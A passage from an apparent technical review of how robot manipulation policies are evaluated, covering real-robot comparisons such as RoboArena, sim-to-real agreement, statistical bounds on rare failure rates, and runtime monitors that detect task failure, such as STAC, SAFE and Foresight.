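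A LIBERO-Plus score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers disclose whether they used that training data. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) separately marks policies trained on it in its comparison. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tries to limit the problem by testing on eight tasks absent from its 39,390 training recordings. But the recordings contain the same kinds of change as the tests, so a policy trained on them would face new tasks under familiar disturbances. Testing for disturbances that nobody anticipated would require keeping whole kinds of change out of the public data.

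## Testing on real robots and estimating rare failures

A simulated benchmark, however well designed, only measures how a policy performs on a simulated robot. Tests on physical robots come closer to real use, but they are slow. Even the largest involve too few rollouts to show that a dangerous failure is rare.

### What a real test adds, and what it costs

A physical test brings in conditions that simulators leave out or only approximate:

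- *Contact*: a wet handle slips and a paper cup buckles. In a simulator, the grip depends on friction and stiffness values that somebody chose.
- *Sensor noise*: real cameras deliver glare, blur and shifting shadows.
- *Delay*: the scene keeps changing while the policy computes, whereas some simulations pause.
- *Wear*: over weeks of use, gripper pads get smoother and screws work loose.
- *People*: somebody moves the cup or reaches across the arm.

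Testing on real robots takes time, labour and equipment. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) write in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers usually run 10 to 60 rollouts per setting, because a person has to reset the scene each time and large policies compute slowly. An untested policy can also damage the robot, so someone has to be ready to stop it.

### RoboArena

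Most labs compare policies on a fixed list of tasks in one room. Other labs then struggle to copy the layout, the lighting and the camera positions, and a short list says little about a policy that is supposed to work anywhere. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, gave up the fixed list. Evaluators at seven universities tested seven policies on the same kind of single-armed robot, in whatever scenes they liked. A comparison goes like this:

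1. A central server picks two policies at random. The evaluator receives only their network addresses and doesn't know which policies they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and types an instruction.
3. The robot attempts the task with policy A and then with policy B, from starting scenes that the evaluator matches as closely as possible.
4. The evaluator gives each rollout a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better policy and explains the choice.

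Researchers often use the *Bradley–Terry model* to turn these preferences into a ranking. It gives each policy an ability θ and sets the chance that A beats B at 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). A has a 50% chance of winning if the abilities are equal, and a 73% chance if its ability is higher by 1. Researchers then find the abilities that best fit all the recorded preferences.

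The basic model does not account for the task, but comparing two policies on a task that is trivial or hopeless for both gives little evidence about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added hidden groups of tasks to the model. Each group has its own difficulty, and each policy can be stronger or weaker on it than its overall ability suggests. The fitting procedure infers the groups, their difficulties and each policy's strength on them from the preferences alone.

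To check the method, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 612 comparisons and 4,284 rollouts. The average progress scores gave a reference ranking. Rankings from the blind comparisons matched it better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 rollouts per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. Some of this advantage arises because the blind comparisons, unlike the conventional test, share their tasks, rooms and evaluators with the reference ranking.

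The policies were most reliable at picking up, pushing and opening things. They did worse with tools, cloth, precise alignment and instructions with several steps. In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. Often in these cases, the scores were equal but one policy had moved more quickly or decisively.

### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking shows which policy is better but not how often it fails, which a buyer also needs to know. In this invented example, the two policies in each pair attempt the same tasks independently, and a comparison counts only if exactly one succeeds.

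| | A's success rate | B's success rate | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | A's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pair | 90% | 80% | 18% | 8% | 69% |
| Weak pair | 20% | 10% | 18% | 8% | 69% |

The two pairs have identical head-to-head records, although policy A fails once in ten attempts in the strong pair and eight times in ten in the weak pair. Progress scores would differ between the pairs, but they also depend on the tasks. Atreya and colleagues expect evaluators to choose harder tasks as policies improve, so the average score could stay the same while the policies get better.

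Neither figure measures danger. Evaluators use their own criteria to judge which policy is better, and a fast, confident movement that wins a comparison at an empty table may be the worse of the two beside a child. A specially trained evaluator also tries out each new policy before it enters the pool, ready to intervene if it is about to damage the robot. This precaution is sensible, but it excludes the policies most likely to do harm from the results.

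### How three simulators build their scenes

RoboArena's evaluators change the room, the objects and the task together, so their results can't isolate the effect of moving the camera. A simulator can change one thing at a time and run thousands of rollouts overnight, but it can stand in for a real test only if its results predict real ones well. Three recent benchmarks try to measure this, and each builds its scenes differently.

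*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds simulated scenes from video of real rooms. A user films the scene for two to five minutes, and software rebuilds it as small coloured discs that a computer can render from any angle, including from a moving wrist camera. A second program extracts solid surfaces for the physics simulation. The user scans the robot separately, and a generative model makes the objects from photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total. The physics is cruder than the images because users estimate the objects' masses and leave the contact settings at their defaults.

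Policies trained on real images still did poorly in these scenes, so Jain and colleagues briefly retrained each one on a mixture of 90% real data and 10% simulated data from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes. Without this step, the simulator's rankings of the policies were inaccurate, and too much of it reduced agreement with the real results again. The simulator therefore tests a slightly modified version of each policy.

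They also looked for the cause of the gap. The policy's performance did not drop when it received real images and the arm followed simulated joint movements, but it fell by about 25% when the policy received simulated images and the real arm moved. They conclude that the images are the main problem. However, the second test also used simulated objects, so unrealistic contact may account for some of the fall.

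*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) assembles scenes from a catalogue of about 300 objects. People made the 120 benchmark tasks by hand, and a language model can add more. Given a theme such as "messy counter", the model lists objects and the relations between them, such as an apple on a plate. A solver turns these into positions, and a short physics simulation checks whether anything moves by more than about two centimetres. If the apple rolls off the plate, the language model receives an error message and revises the plan. The policies train only on real data, so they cannot have memorized the simulated scenes.

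X Square Robot's engineers concentrated on the arm (*X2Real Technical Report*, 2026). They recorded the real robot's movements, replayed the commands in simulation and adjusted the controller until the simulated gripper followed the same path to within millimetres. To compare simulated results with real ones, they recreated eight real test scenes in simulation, matching the lights, objects and robot by hand.

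### Measuring agreement with real robots

A *Pearson correlation* measures how closely pairs of simulated and real scores follow a straight line, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. A *Spearman correlation* compares only the rankings, so it equals 1 whenever the simulated ranking matches the real one.

| | PolaRiS | RoboLab | X2Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
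| Scenes | Video scans of real rooms | New arrangements of catalogue objects | Hand-matched copies of real test scenes |
| What the scores compare | Different policies in six pairs of real and simulated scenes | Four policies, by overall score | One policy on eight tasks |
| Agreement with the paired real tests | Pearson 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene | None run | Pearson 0.84 for progress, 0.74 for success |
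| Agreement with RoboArena | Pearson 0.98 | Spearman 1.00, Pearson 0.68 | None reported |

These figures measure different things. The 0.9 for PolaRiS means that policies that do better in a simulated scene generally also do better in the real one, while the 0.84 for X2Real means that tasks that are harder for one policy in simulation are generally also harder for it in reality. A simulator could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the X2Real figure doesn't show how well its simulator ranks policies.

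The samples are also small. Four policies can be ranked in 24 orders, so a simulator that ranked them at random would reproduce RoboArena's order about 4% of the time. Yang and colleagues' Pearson correlation of 0.68 is hard to interpret because it measures how closely success rates and Elo ratings follow a straight line. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses and need not rise linearly with success rates.

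The evidence still favours simulators like these over older benchmarks for choosing between policies that handle rigid objects. Jain and colleagues found that nearly all their policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, but ranged from good to poor on real robots. It is also more practical to change one condition at a time in a simulator. On two simple RoboLab tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 85% of rollouts when the outside camera moved, 60% when the wrist camera moved, and at least 90% when the lighting changed.

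These comparisons don't support conclusions about cloth, soft objects or complicated contact. Jain and colleagues note that their scenes cover only a small part of what RoboArena tests, and Yang and colleagues list cloth, cables and tasks that need precise force among RoboLab's gaps. Simulated tests can also leave out decision speed. In X2Real, the simulation paused while GPT-6 Astra took more than 30 seconds over each decision. Its success rate was 36%, compared with 34% for the company's own policy, but nobody could run it that way beside a moving person.

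### The right order with the wrong failure rate

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still give badly wrong failure rates. This would happen, for example, if every policy failed ten times as often in reality as in simulation.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Simulated failures | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.5% | 95% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| B | 99% | 90% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
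| C | 98% | 80% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |

Both correlations equal 1, because the order is right and the points lie exactly on a line. A developer would correctly pick the best policy but could misjudge whether policy A was ready for a kitchen, expecting one failure in 200 rollouts when there would be ten.

Simulators can also underestimate how well a policy works on a real robot. X Square Robot's policy placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real rollouts but never in simulation. When a simulated attempt went wrong, the legs of the glasses could fold, and the policy had not been trained on folded glasses. On another task, putting a spoon in a bowl, the success rates were fairly close, at 100% in reality and 80% in simulation. However, the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one typically needed many attempts, so a study of retries in that simulator would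 not have applied to the real robot.

Differences in when a test ends can also create a gap between simulated and real success rates. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at Toyota Research Institute found that their policies turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped each rollout at a fixed time, whereas a person decided when to end the real ones. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real rollouts, the real success rate fell to a level similar to the simulated one.

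A correlation can hide all of these problems. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes more direct checks: comparing success rates in matched scenes, comparing movements, and estimating the probability that the real success rate exceeds a required level, given the simulated rate. The last is closest to what a buyer needs, but the team describes it as future work.

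### Video models as test environments

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what will happen next. To test a policy, researchers give the model a starting image and the policy's actions, and it predicts the images that the robot's cameras would record. The policy chooses its next actions from those images, and the process repeats. Researchers don't have to scan a room or set the friction of a cup, because the network has learned from recordings how scenes change.

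Jain and colleagues tested one open model, Ctrl-World, and had people score the generated videos. When the robot touched objects, the videos often showed things that could not have happened, which made them hard to score and led to clear errors in the ranking. To measure these errors, the team found, for each policy, the largest real difference in performance between it and any policy that the test put in the wrong order relative to it. These differences averaged 0.22 for Ctrl-World, or 22 points on a scale of 100. They note that other teams have had promising results in narrower settings, and newer models may do better.

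Even with more realistic images, a world model trained on competent demonstrations has the same gaps in its data as a policy trained on them, and it may show a grasp succeeding because grasps in its data usually succeed. The test is then least reliable in the situations where the policy is most likely to fail. Force is also hard to judge from images, because a grip that almost cracks a glass can look the same as a gentle one. A physics simulator's accuracy in such cases is limited by its settings, but an engineer can at least inspect and correct those settings.

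### Comparing two policies fairly

Policies still need to be tested on real robots, and the precision of a measured success rate depends on the number of rollouts. Yang and colleagues calculated for RoboLab that a success rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±30 percentage points after 10 rollouts and about ±10 points after 100. The same formula gives about ±14 points after 50 rollouts.

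The TRI LBM Team ran one of the most careful comparisons on real robots so far. They trained *large behaviour models*, which are policies that learn many tasks at once, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The trials were blind and in random order, so the people running them could not favour the new method in close calls. For each combination of task, policy and condition, the team ran 50 rollouts on real robots (1,800 in total) and 200 in simulation.

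On tasks included in their broad training, the large models outperformed single-task policies after further training on each task, mainly when conditions changed. In simulation, their advantage was statistically significant on 3 of 16 tasks in familiar conditions and 10 of 16 under distribution shift, so testing only in familiar conditions would have missed much of the benefit. On real robots, it was significant on two of three tasks in familiar conditions and two of five under shift.

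One fault appeared under familiar conditions but not under shifted ones. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, a large model never moved the robot from its starting position in 89 of 200 familiar rollouts. A tester running only five of these rollouts would have had about a 5% chance of missing the fault, but the chance would be 95% for a fault that occurs in one rollout out of a hundred.

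The team made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates of around 50%, because differences between policies show up best there. They stress that these rates can easily rise or fall with the difficulty of the test. The design works well for comparing policies, but the success rates are of little use for estimating how often a robot would fail in use.

The number of rollouts needed to compare two policies depends on the gap between their success rates, so fifty may be more than necessary or far too few. By a standard calculation, distinguishing 82% from 35% takes about a dozen rollouts per policy, while distinguishing 55% from 45% takes about 300, allowing a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the new policy better and a 20% risk of missing a real improvement. The evaluator doesn't know the gap in advance, and so may be tempted to add rollouts after seeing inconclusive results.

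Checking results repeatedly and stopping as soon as a difference appears inflates the false positive rate of an ordinary statistical test. Suppose two policies are equally good, and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 rollouts, stopping at the first significant result. The evaluator will wrongly report a difference about 14% of the time, because each test is another chance of a false positive.

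Snyder and colleagues, from Toyota Research Institute and Princeton University, designed a test called STEP that lets an evaluator check the results repeatedly while comparing two policies. The evaluator first sets the acceptable risk of a false conclusion and the maximum number of rollouts. After each pair of rollouts, one per policy, a rule based on the two success counts determines whether to conclude that the new policy is better, conclude that the old one is better, or continue. The rule spreads the permitted risk over all the checks, so the total risk stays within the limit. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a conclusion.

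STEP needed up to 32% fewer rollouts than earlier sequential tests, with the largest reduction when the policies were hard to tell apart. In one comparison across several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated rollouts. Like RoboArena, it shows only which policy is better, so an evaluator who stops after 15 rollouts because the winner is obvious still knows very little about how often that policy fails.

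### Showing that a failure is rare

Suppose a robot puts the cup in the sink 50 times without a failure. The usual formula for a margin of error gives zero here, which cannot be right. The calculation should instead use the chance of seeing no failures, which is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* rollouts of a policy that fails with probability *p*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. For 50 rollouts, it is 5.8%.

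A handy approximation is 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Rollouts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Robot time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 200 | 1.5% | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 33 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 hours |

A household robot that does 20 tasks a day would fail more than once a day on average at a failure rate of 5.8%, and once every 500 days at 0.01%. The lower rate is excellent if a failure means a dropped spoon, but if it means a scalded hand, a fleet of 1,000 such robots would still cause two of these injuries a day.

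Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 rollouts without a failure. That is 1,000 hours of robot time, or six weeks of running day and night, not counting scene resets. Twenty arms running in parallel could finish in a little over two days. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 rollouts, and a second raises it to about 63,000.

The calculation assumes that the rollouts are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as future use. Snyder and colleagues make a similar assumption for STEP, that each starting scene is a fresh random draw. Robot tests can easily violate these assumptions. Suppose the 50 rollouts use five cups, ten times each, and whether the robot fails depends almost entirely on the cup. The test then amounts to about five independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate after five trials without a failure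 is 45%. If all 50 rollouts take place in one kitchen, they provide even less evidence about how often the robot would fail in another.

A bound on the failure rate also applies to only one version of the policy. The TRI LBM Team note that their uncertainty estimates describe individual trained models and do not include the randomness of training. If a developer retrains the policy after 20,000 rollouts without a failure, those rollouts do not count as evidence about the new version unless there is other reason to believe it behaves like the old one. Logs from robots in service can add far more hours than lab testing, provided that the logs include every failure and the software stays the same.

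A developer can run 30,000 simulated rollouts quickly, but if none fail, that bounds only the failure rate in the simulator. To apply the bound to the real robot, the developer would have to know that the simulator misses fewer than one real failure in 10,000 rollouts, and checking that takes as many real rollouts as bounding the robot's failure rate directly.

### Edge cases and the search for failures

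An *edge case* is a situation that is rare, dangerous to stage, or both. A cup frozen to the counter is rare but safe to test. A child reaching into the sink is common in many homes, but nobody should stage it with a real child and an unproven robot. A child grabbing a cup of boiling water just as the gripper lets go is both rare and dangerous to stage. An edge case is not necessarily out-of-distribution, since the training data may include some rare situations and may lack common objects such as wine glasses.

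Random testing is a poor way to find edge cases. If a situation comes up once in 5,000 rollouts, a 50-rollout test has a 1% chance of including it. Engineers can look for failures deliberately instead, usually in simulation. For the cup task, a search could work like this:

1. Choose what may vary, such as the cup's position, the lighting and the angle of the wrist camera.
2. Run some rollouts and score how close each one came to failing, for example by the smallest gap between the arm and the tap.
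3. Generate new conditions similar to those of the worst rollouts, and repeat.
4. Reproduce the failures on a real robot, with a foam cup or a dummy where necessary.

The last step matters because a search is also good at finding faults in the simulator. In X2Real, for example, a search would quickly have found that the robot could never put glasses on a shelf, a failure caused by the simulator.

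Injury records can also supply dangerous situations for tests. ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses scenarios based on robot safety limits and written accounts of real injuries, including generated images and videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous. It tests whether AI models recognize the risk and would intervene. The scenarios depend less on what engineers imagine, and nobody has to stage them. They test a model's judgement, which is part of the decision safety described earlier. But a model can correctly identify a kettle near a child as dangerous and still control an arm that knocks it over. Records of human accidents also contain few of the injuries that only a robot would cause.

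Failures found by a search do not show how often a robot will fail in normal use, because the search favors conditions that make it fail. Suppose a search of 1,000 rollouts finds 200 failures, all with a tilted wrist camera and a shiny cup, and the robot fails half the time under those conditions. The 20% failure rate applies only to the search, since the rate in real kitchens depends on how often the combination occurs there. If it occurs in one kitchen rollout out of 50, it causes a failure in 1% of kitchen rollouts. If it occurs in one out of 10,000, it causes one failure in 20,000. The same search results are compatible with failure rates that differ by a factor of 200.

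To estimate the failure rate in use from a search's results, an analyst needs to know how often each condition occurs in use, and can then give less weight to conditions the search tried too often and more to those it tried too rarely. Yang and colleagues make a similar correction when they estimate which camera and object positions are associated with success in RoboLab. They treat every position within the tested range as equally likely, which is reasonable for finding weaknesses but doesn't match how cameras and cups are distributed in homes. No weighting can correct for conditions the search never tried, so a search that finds no failures does not justify the 3/*n* bound, even after 30,000 rollouts.

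## Detecting failure while the robot is running

Testing before deployment can miss a failure that happens once in thousands of rollouts, so a robot also needs a runtime monitor. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) want the monitor to predict failure as early as possible from the rollout so far, without flagging rollouts that succeed.

These goals conflict because there is little evidence early on. If the gripper has just closed beside the cup, the rollout may still succeed on a second try, so the monitor also has to estimate whether the policy can recover.

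Monitors use several kinds of evidence, and each suits some failures better than others. Three failures of the cup task show the differences:

- *Fallen cup*: the gripper knocks the cup over and then pushes it around the counter.
- *Wavering arm*: the arm moves back and forth between the handle and the rim until time runs out.
- *Wrong place*: the arm smoothly sets the cup on the draining board and stops.

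### Giving credit for early alarms

Balanced accuracy does not depend on when the alarm comes. Römer and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that later papers call *time-weighted accuracy*. A failure detected at time *t* in a rollout of length *T* scores 1 − *t*/*T* instead of 1, and a missed failure scores 0. The measure averages these scores over all failures, then averages the result with the share of successful rollouts that trigger no alarm.

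The invented monitor from the first section catches three of five failures and flags one of five successes. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the 60% of failures it catches and the 80% of successes it leaves alone, or 70%. If its three true alarms come 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through their runs, they score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the two missed failures score 0. The average over all five failures is 0.3, so the time-weighted accuracy is (0.3 + 0.8)/2, or 0.55.

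A monitor that waited until the last moment and was then always right would have a balanced accuracy of 100% but a time-weighted accuracy of 0.5, the same as a monitor that never raises an alarm. The measure also depends on the time limit. If a robot gets stuck, an alarm after 20 seconds scores 0.5 when the limit is 40 seconds and 0.75 when it is 80. Because the measure doesn't record when the harm occurs, an alarm just after the cup has shattered can still get a high score.

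### Unfamiliar observations

A monitor can look for observations that differ from those in successful runs. FAIL-Detect, the method of Xu and colleagues, does this without any examples of failure. Its most consistent score, logpZO, works as follows:

1. Train a network on observations from successful runs, each combining image features and the robot's joint readings. The network learns a smooth transformation that turns these observations into standard random noise, with a bell curve in every dimension.
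2. During a rollout, apply the same transformation to the latest observation, giving a point *Z*.
3. Use the squared distance of *Z* from the centre, ‖*Z*‖², as the failure score.

Familiar observations map to values of *Z* that are typical of such noise. With 100 dimensions, for example, ‖*Z*‖² would typically be around 100, and a value of 250 would be extremely unlikely. The fallen cup could produce such a value if no successful run included a fallen cup.

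In simulation, logpZO was one of the top three of nine scores in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons. Its alarms often coincided with visible events, such as a square nut slipping out of the gripper. On one task, logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per decision.

The score uses only the two most recent observations, so it could miss an arm that hovers over the cup. Each image looks normal on its own. Xu and colleagues also found that their learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, more than on the images. A gripper that closes at the usual moment but beside the cup could then pass as normal.

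### Inconsistent and uncertain actions

A robot's planned actions may keep changing even when its surroundings are familiar. STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), developed by Agia and colleagues, checks for such changes by comparing successive action chunks where they overlap. If a policy predicts 50 actions and executes 25 before predicting again, the second half of one chunk covers the same period as the first half of the next.

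Comparing two single chunks would be misleading, because a policy that samples its actions at random may pick the handle once and the rim the next time. STAC therefore samples many chunks at each decision and measures the distance between the two sets. If half of the samples favour the handle and half the rim on both occasions, the distance is close to zero. It is large if nearly all of them favour the handle and then, a moment later, the rim. STAC adds up these distances over the rollout:

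η<sub>*t*</sub> = *D*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2</sub> + … + *D*<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *D*<sub>*i*</sub> is the distance between the overlapping parts at the *i*-th comparison. An alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold set from successful rollouts.

On a simulated box-closing task, STAC caught 99% of the failures and flagged 6% of the successes. Three monitors, which measured how unusual the images were, flagged every success when the box had unfamiliar dimensions. But STAC caught only 44% of failures in tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, as the arm does when it puts the cup in the wrong place.

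The running sum also grows with the length of the rollout. Successful rollouts end early and failed ones usually run to the time limit, so even modest distances eventually add up to a high total. Römer and colleagues found that summing scores over the whole rollout could raise accuracy but made alarms much later, and concluded that the sum mainly detects failed rollouts by their length. The same concern applies to any cumulative score unless testers compare rollouts at the same point in time, as VLA-Scope did for its early results. STAC is also slow to compute, taking Xu and colleagues 1.45 seconds with 256 samples per decision.

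Römer and colleagues' own monitor, FIPER, measures how scattered the sampled actions are at a single decision. It divides the range of possible gripper positions into bins and computes the *entropy*, which is low when the samples fall into a few bins and high when they spread over many. If half of the samples put the gripper at the handle and half at the rim, 10 centimetres away, the entropy is only one bit, although the standard deviation is 5 centimetres. If the samples instead spread evenly over eight bins one centimetre apart, the standard deviation falls to 2.3 centimetres but the entropy rises to three bits. The entropy is therefore higher in the second case, where the policy has no clear plan, while the standard deviation is higher in the first, where it has two.

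For its novelty score, FIPER trains one network to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network with random weights, using only observations from successful rollouts. The two outputs tend to differ on unfamiliar observations. FIPER sums each score over a short recent window and normally raises an alarm only when both sums are high, but Römer and colleagues also tested alarms triggered by either one. The table averages results over five tasks, three simulated and two real. It gives detection time as a share of the maximum rollout length and includes only the failures caught.

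| Alarm condition | Thresholds | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Stricter | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score high | Stricter | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Both scores high | Looser | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score high | Looser | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Raising an alarm only when both scores indicate a failure prevents many false alarms. But Römer and colleagues suggest that either score should be enough when a failure could hurt someone or damage something expensive.

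### A second model that follows the task

A robot's images can be familiar and its actions consistent even when the cup has not reached the right place. To check progress, Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model to STAC and called the combination Sentinel. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It generates its reasoning as text and then outputs "ok" or "failure". Sentinel raises an alarm if either the model or STAC flags a failure.

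In the tests with mostly consistent failures, STAC alone caught 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. Across all the simulated and real tests, the two together detected over 97% of failures. The real test covered only 20 attempts by a mobile robot to push a chair, ten successful and ten failed. STAC caught eight of the failures, the vision-language model caught nine, and together they caught all ten, with one false alarm.

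The 97% figure does not count false alarms. On the box-closing task, Sentinel wrongly flagged 13% of successful rollouts, compared with 6% for STAC alone. The model also needed the video. When GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, received only a single image, it classified every rollout as a failure.

GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable for a robot that is making no progress, since STAC handles the erratic failures that need a quick response. But a consistent failure can also be urgent, such as an arm smoothly pouring boiling water in the wrong place, and Sentinel would depend on the slower GPT-4o to detect it.

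### The policy's internal features

A policy turns its images and instruction into long lists of numbers, called features, before it outputs an action. *SAFE* uses these features to detect failures, which adds little computation because the policy has already produced them. The monitor takes the features *e* from the policy's last layer and passes them through a small network *g*. In the simpler of its two versions, the failure score at time *t* is

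*s*<sub>*t*</sub> = σ(*g*(*e*<sub>1</sub>)) + σ(*g*(*e*<sub>2</sub>)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*<sub>*t*</sub>))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If σ gives 0.1 for 20 decisions and then 0.9 for ten decisions after a missed grasp, the score rises from 2 to 11. Training pushes the score up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. The other version uses a network with memory, an LSTM, and its score stays between 0 and 1.

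The idea came from a two-dimensional plot of features from π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. Features from failing rollouts of different tasks fell in the same region, which suggests that a monitor could detect failures on tasks it was not trained on. To test this, *SAFE* trained monitors on seven of LIBERO's ten long tasks and held out the other three.

The simpler version of SAFE reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.78 on held-out tasks across four combinations of policy and benchmark. The best of the other methods, which measures the distance from the current features to stored examples, averaged 0.74. SAFE led clearly with a π0 model on the SimplerEnv benchmark and with OpenVLA on LIBERO, but methods based on sampled actions did slightly better with π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO.

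SAFE needs failed rollouts for training and can miss failures whose features differ from those of the failures it was trained on. It also requires access to the policy's internals, which users of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra do not have.

### Finding the moment of failure

When a monitor is trained on the outcomes of whole rollouts, some of its labels are wrong. If the robot grasps a cup successfully and then drops it beside the sink, the whole rollout counts as a failure, so the monitor is trained to give even the successful grasp a high failure score. Having people mark the exact moment of each failure would avoid this, but it is slow and expensive.

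Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a monitor to find the moment itself. Like SAFE, it reads the policy's internal features and learns only from whole-rollout outcomes. Its training has two goals:

- The highest score in a failed rollout should exceed the highest score in a successful one by a set margin.
- Within a failed rollout, scores should be higher on average after the failure begins than before it. The method takes the largest jump in the score as the beginning.

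For example, suppose a failed rollout has scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and a successful one peaks at 0.3. The largest jump in the failed rollout comes at the fourth score. The scores average 0.13 before the jump and 0.75 from there on, so the difference of 0.62 satisfies a margin of 0.5. The two rollouts' peaks differ by only 0.5, so with a margin of 1, training would keep pushing them apart. The first goal lets the early, competent part of the failed rollout keep its low scores.

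On held-out tasks, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy was higher than that of SAFE's simpler version in every test.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 0.641 | 0.713 |
| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 0.797 | 0.914 |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen | 0.878 | 0.972 |

Most of the improvement came from the goal of comparing peaks. With OpenVLA, this goal alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.825, averaged over familiar and held-out tasks, and adding the second goal raised it to 0.843. The second goal alone gave only 0.579, because the largest jump in the scores is of little use until the scores already reflect failure. On LIBERO, the alarms tended to come close to the start of the failure, as labeled by GPT-5.2 from the videos.

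Park and colleagues also compared their monitor, Hide-and-Seek, with an open vision-language model of 8 billion parameters. The vision-language model had a balanced accuracy of 0.712 and took 2.3 seconds per check, while Hide-and-Seek took one millisecond. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the vision-language model because a single "failure" verdict at any point counted as an alarm, so it does not show that stronger models make poor monitors.

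### Predicting what the proposed action will do

A scene can look normal just before the arm makes a bad move. Two monitors from 2026 use the proposed action chunk to predict what will happen next, then evaluate the prediction. Both work with a compressed description of the scene, so they don't need to generate realistic video.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a world model called V-JEPA 2-AC, which receives eight recent images and the proposed action chunk at each decision. A second network reads the world model's predictions so far and outputs a failure score. The history matters because, for example, a cup on the counter is expected before a grasp but is evidence of a missed grasp after the arm has lifted.

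Foresight needs no access to the policy's internals. Zhang and colleagues tested it on unusually long tasks. The longest were four household tasks from BEHAVIOR, performed by a policy based on the 2025 challenge winner. The table compares Foresight with the LSTM version of SAFE.

| | LIBERO-Long | ManiSkill-Long | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps in a successful rollout | 253 | 1,484 | 8,557 |
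| ROC-AUC, Foresight | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| ROC-AUC, SAFE | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy, Foresight | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Balanced accuracy, SAFE | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Both monitors do worse as tasks get longer. Foresight's lead is much larger in balanced accuracy, which depends on the alarm threshold, than in ROC-AUC, which doesn't. Zhang and colleagues chose each method's threshold setting by its balanced accuracy on the same cross-validation folds, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data. Measured by ROC-AUC, which avoids this problem, Foresight seems to have a modest advantage on the longer tasks.

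A monitor that doesn't read the policy's internals could in principle work on a policy it wasn't trained on, but this succeeded only in some cases. In real tests, a Foresight monitor trained on rollouts of π0.5 had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on ACT, the chunking policy from Zhao and colleagues. A monitor trained on ACT had a ROC-AUC of 0.56 on π0.5, barely better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that recovery explains the difference. When π0.5 missed the first toy, it sometimes picked up the second and then went back for the first. ACT tended to fail after such a miss, so a monitor trained on it may classify such a recovery as a failure.

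Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, combine prediction with a check of the current scene. They first train a detector that compresses the camera images into a short description and estimates the risk of failure from it. Then they freeze the detector and train a predictor to estimate, from the current description and the proposed actions, what the description will be afterwards. The detector also estimates the risk from this predicted description. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

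Liu and colleagues assign lower risk to the early moments of failed rollouts by training on a risk label that rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This is simpler than searching for the moment of failure, as Hide-and-Seek does, but less accurate if the robot fails in the first few seconds, for example by dropping a cup.

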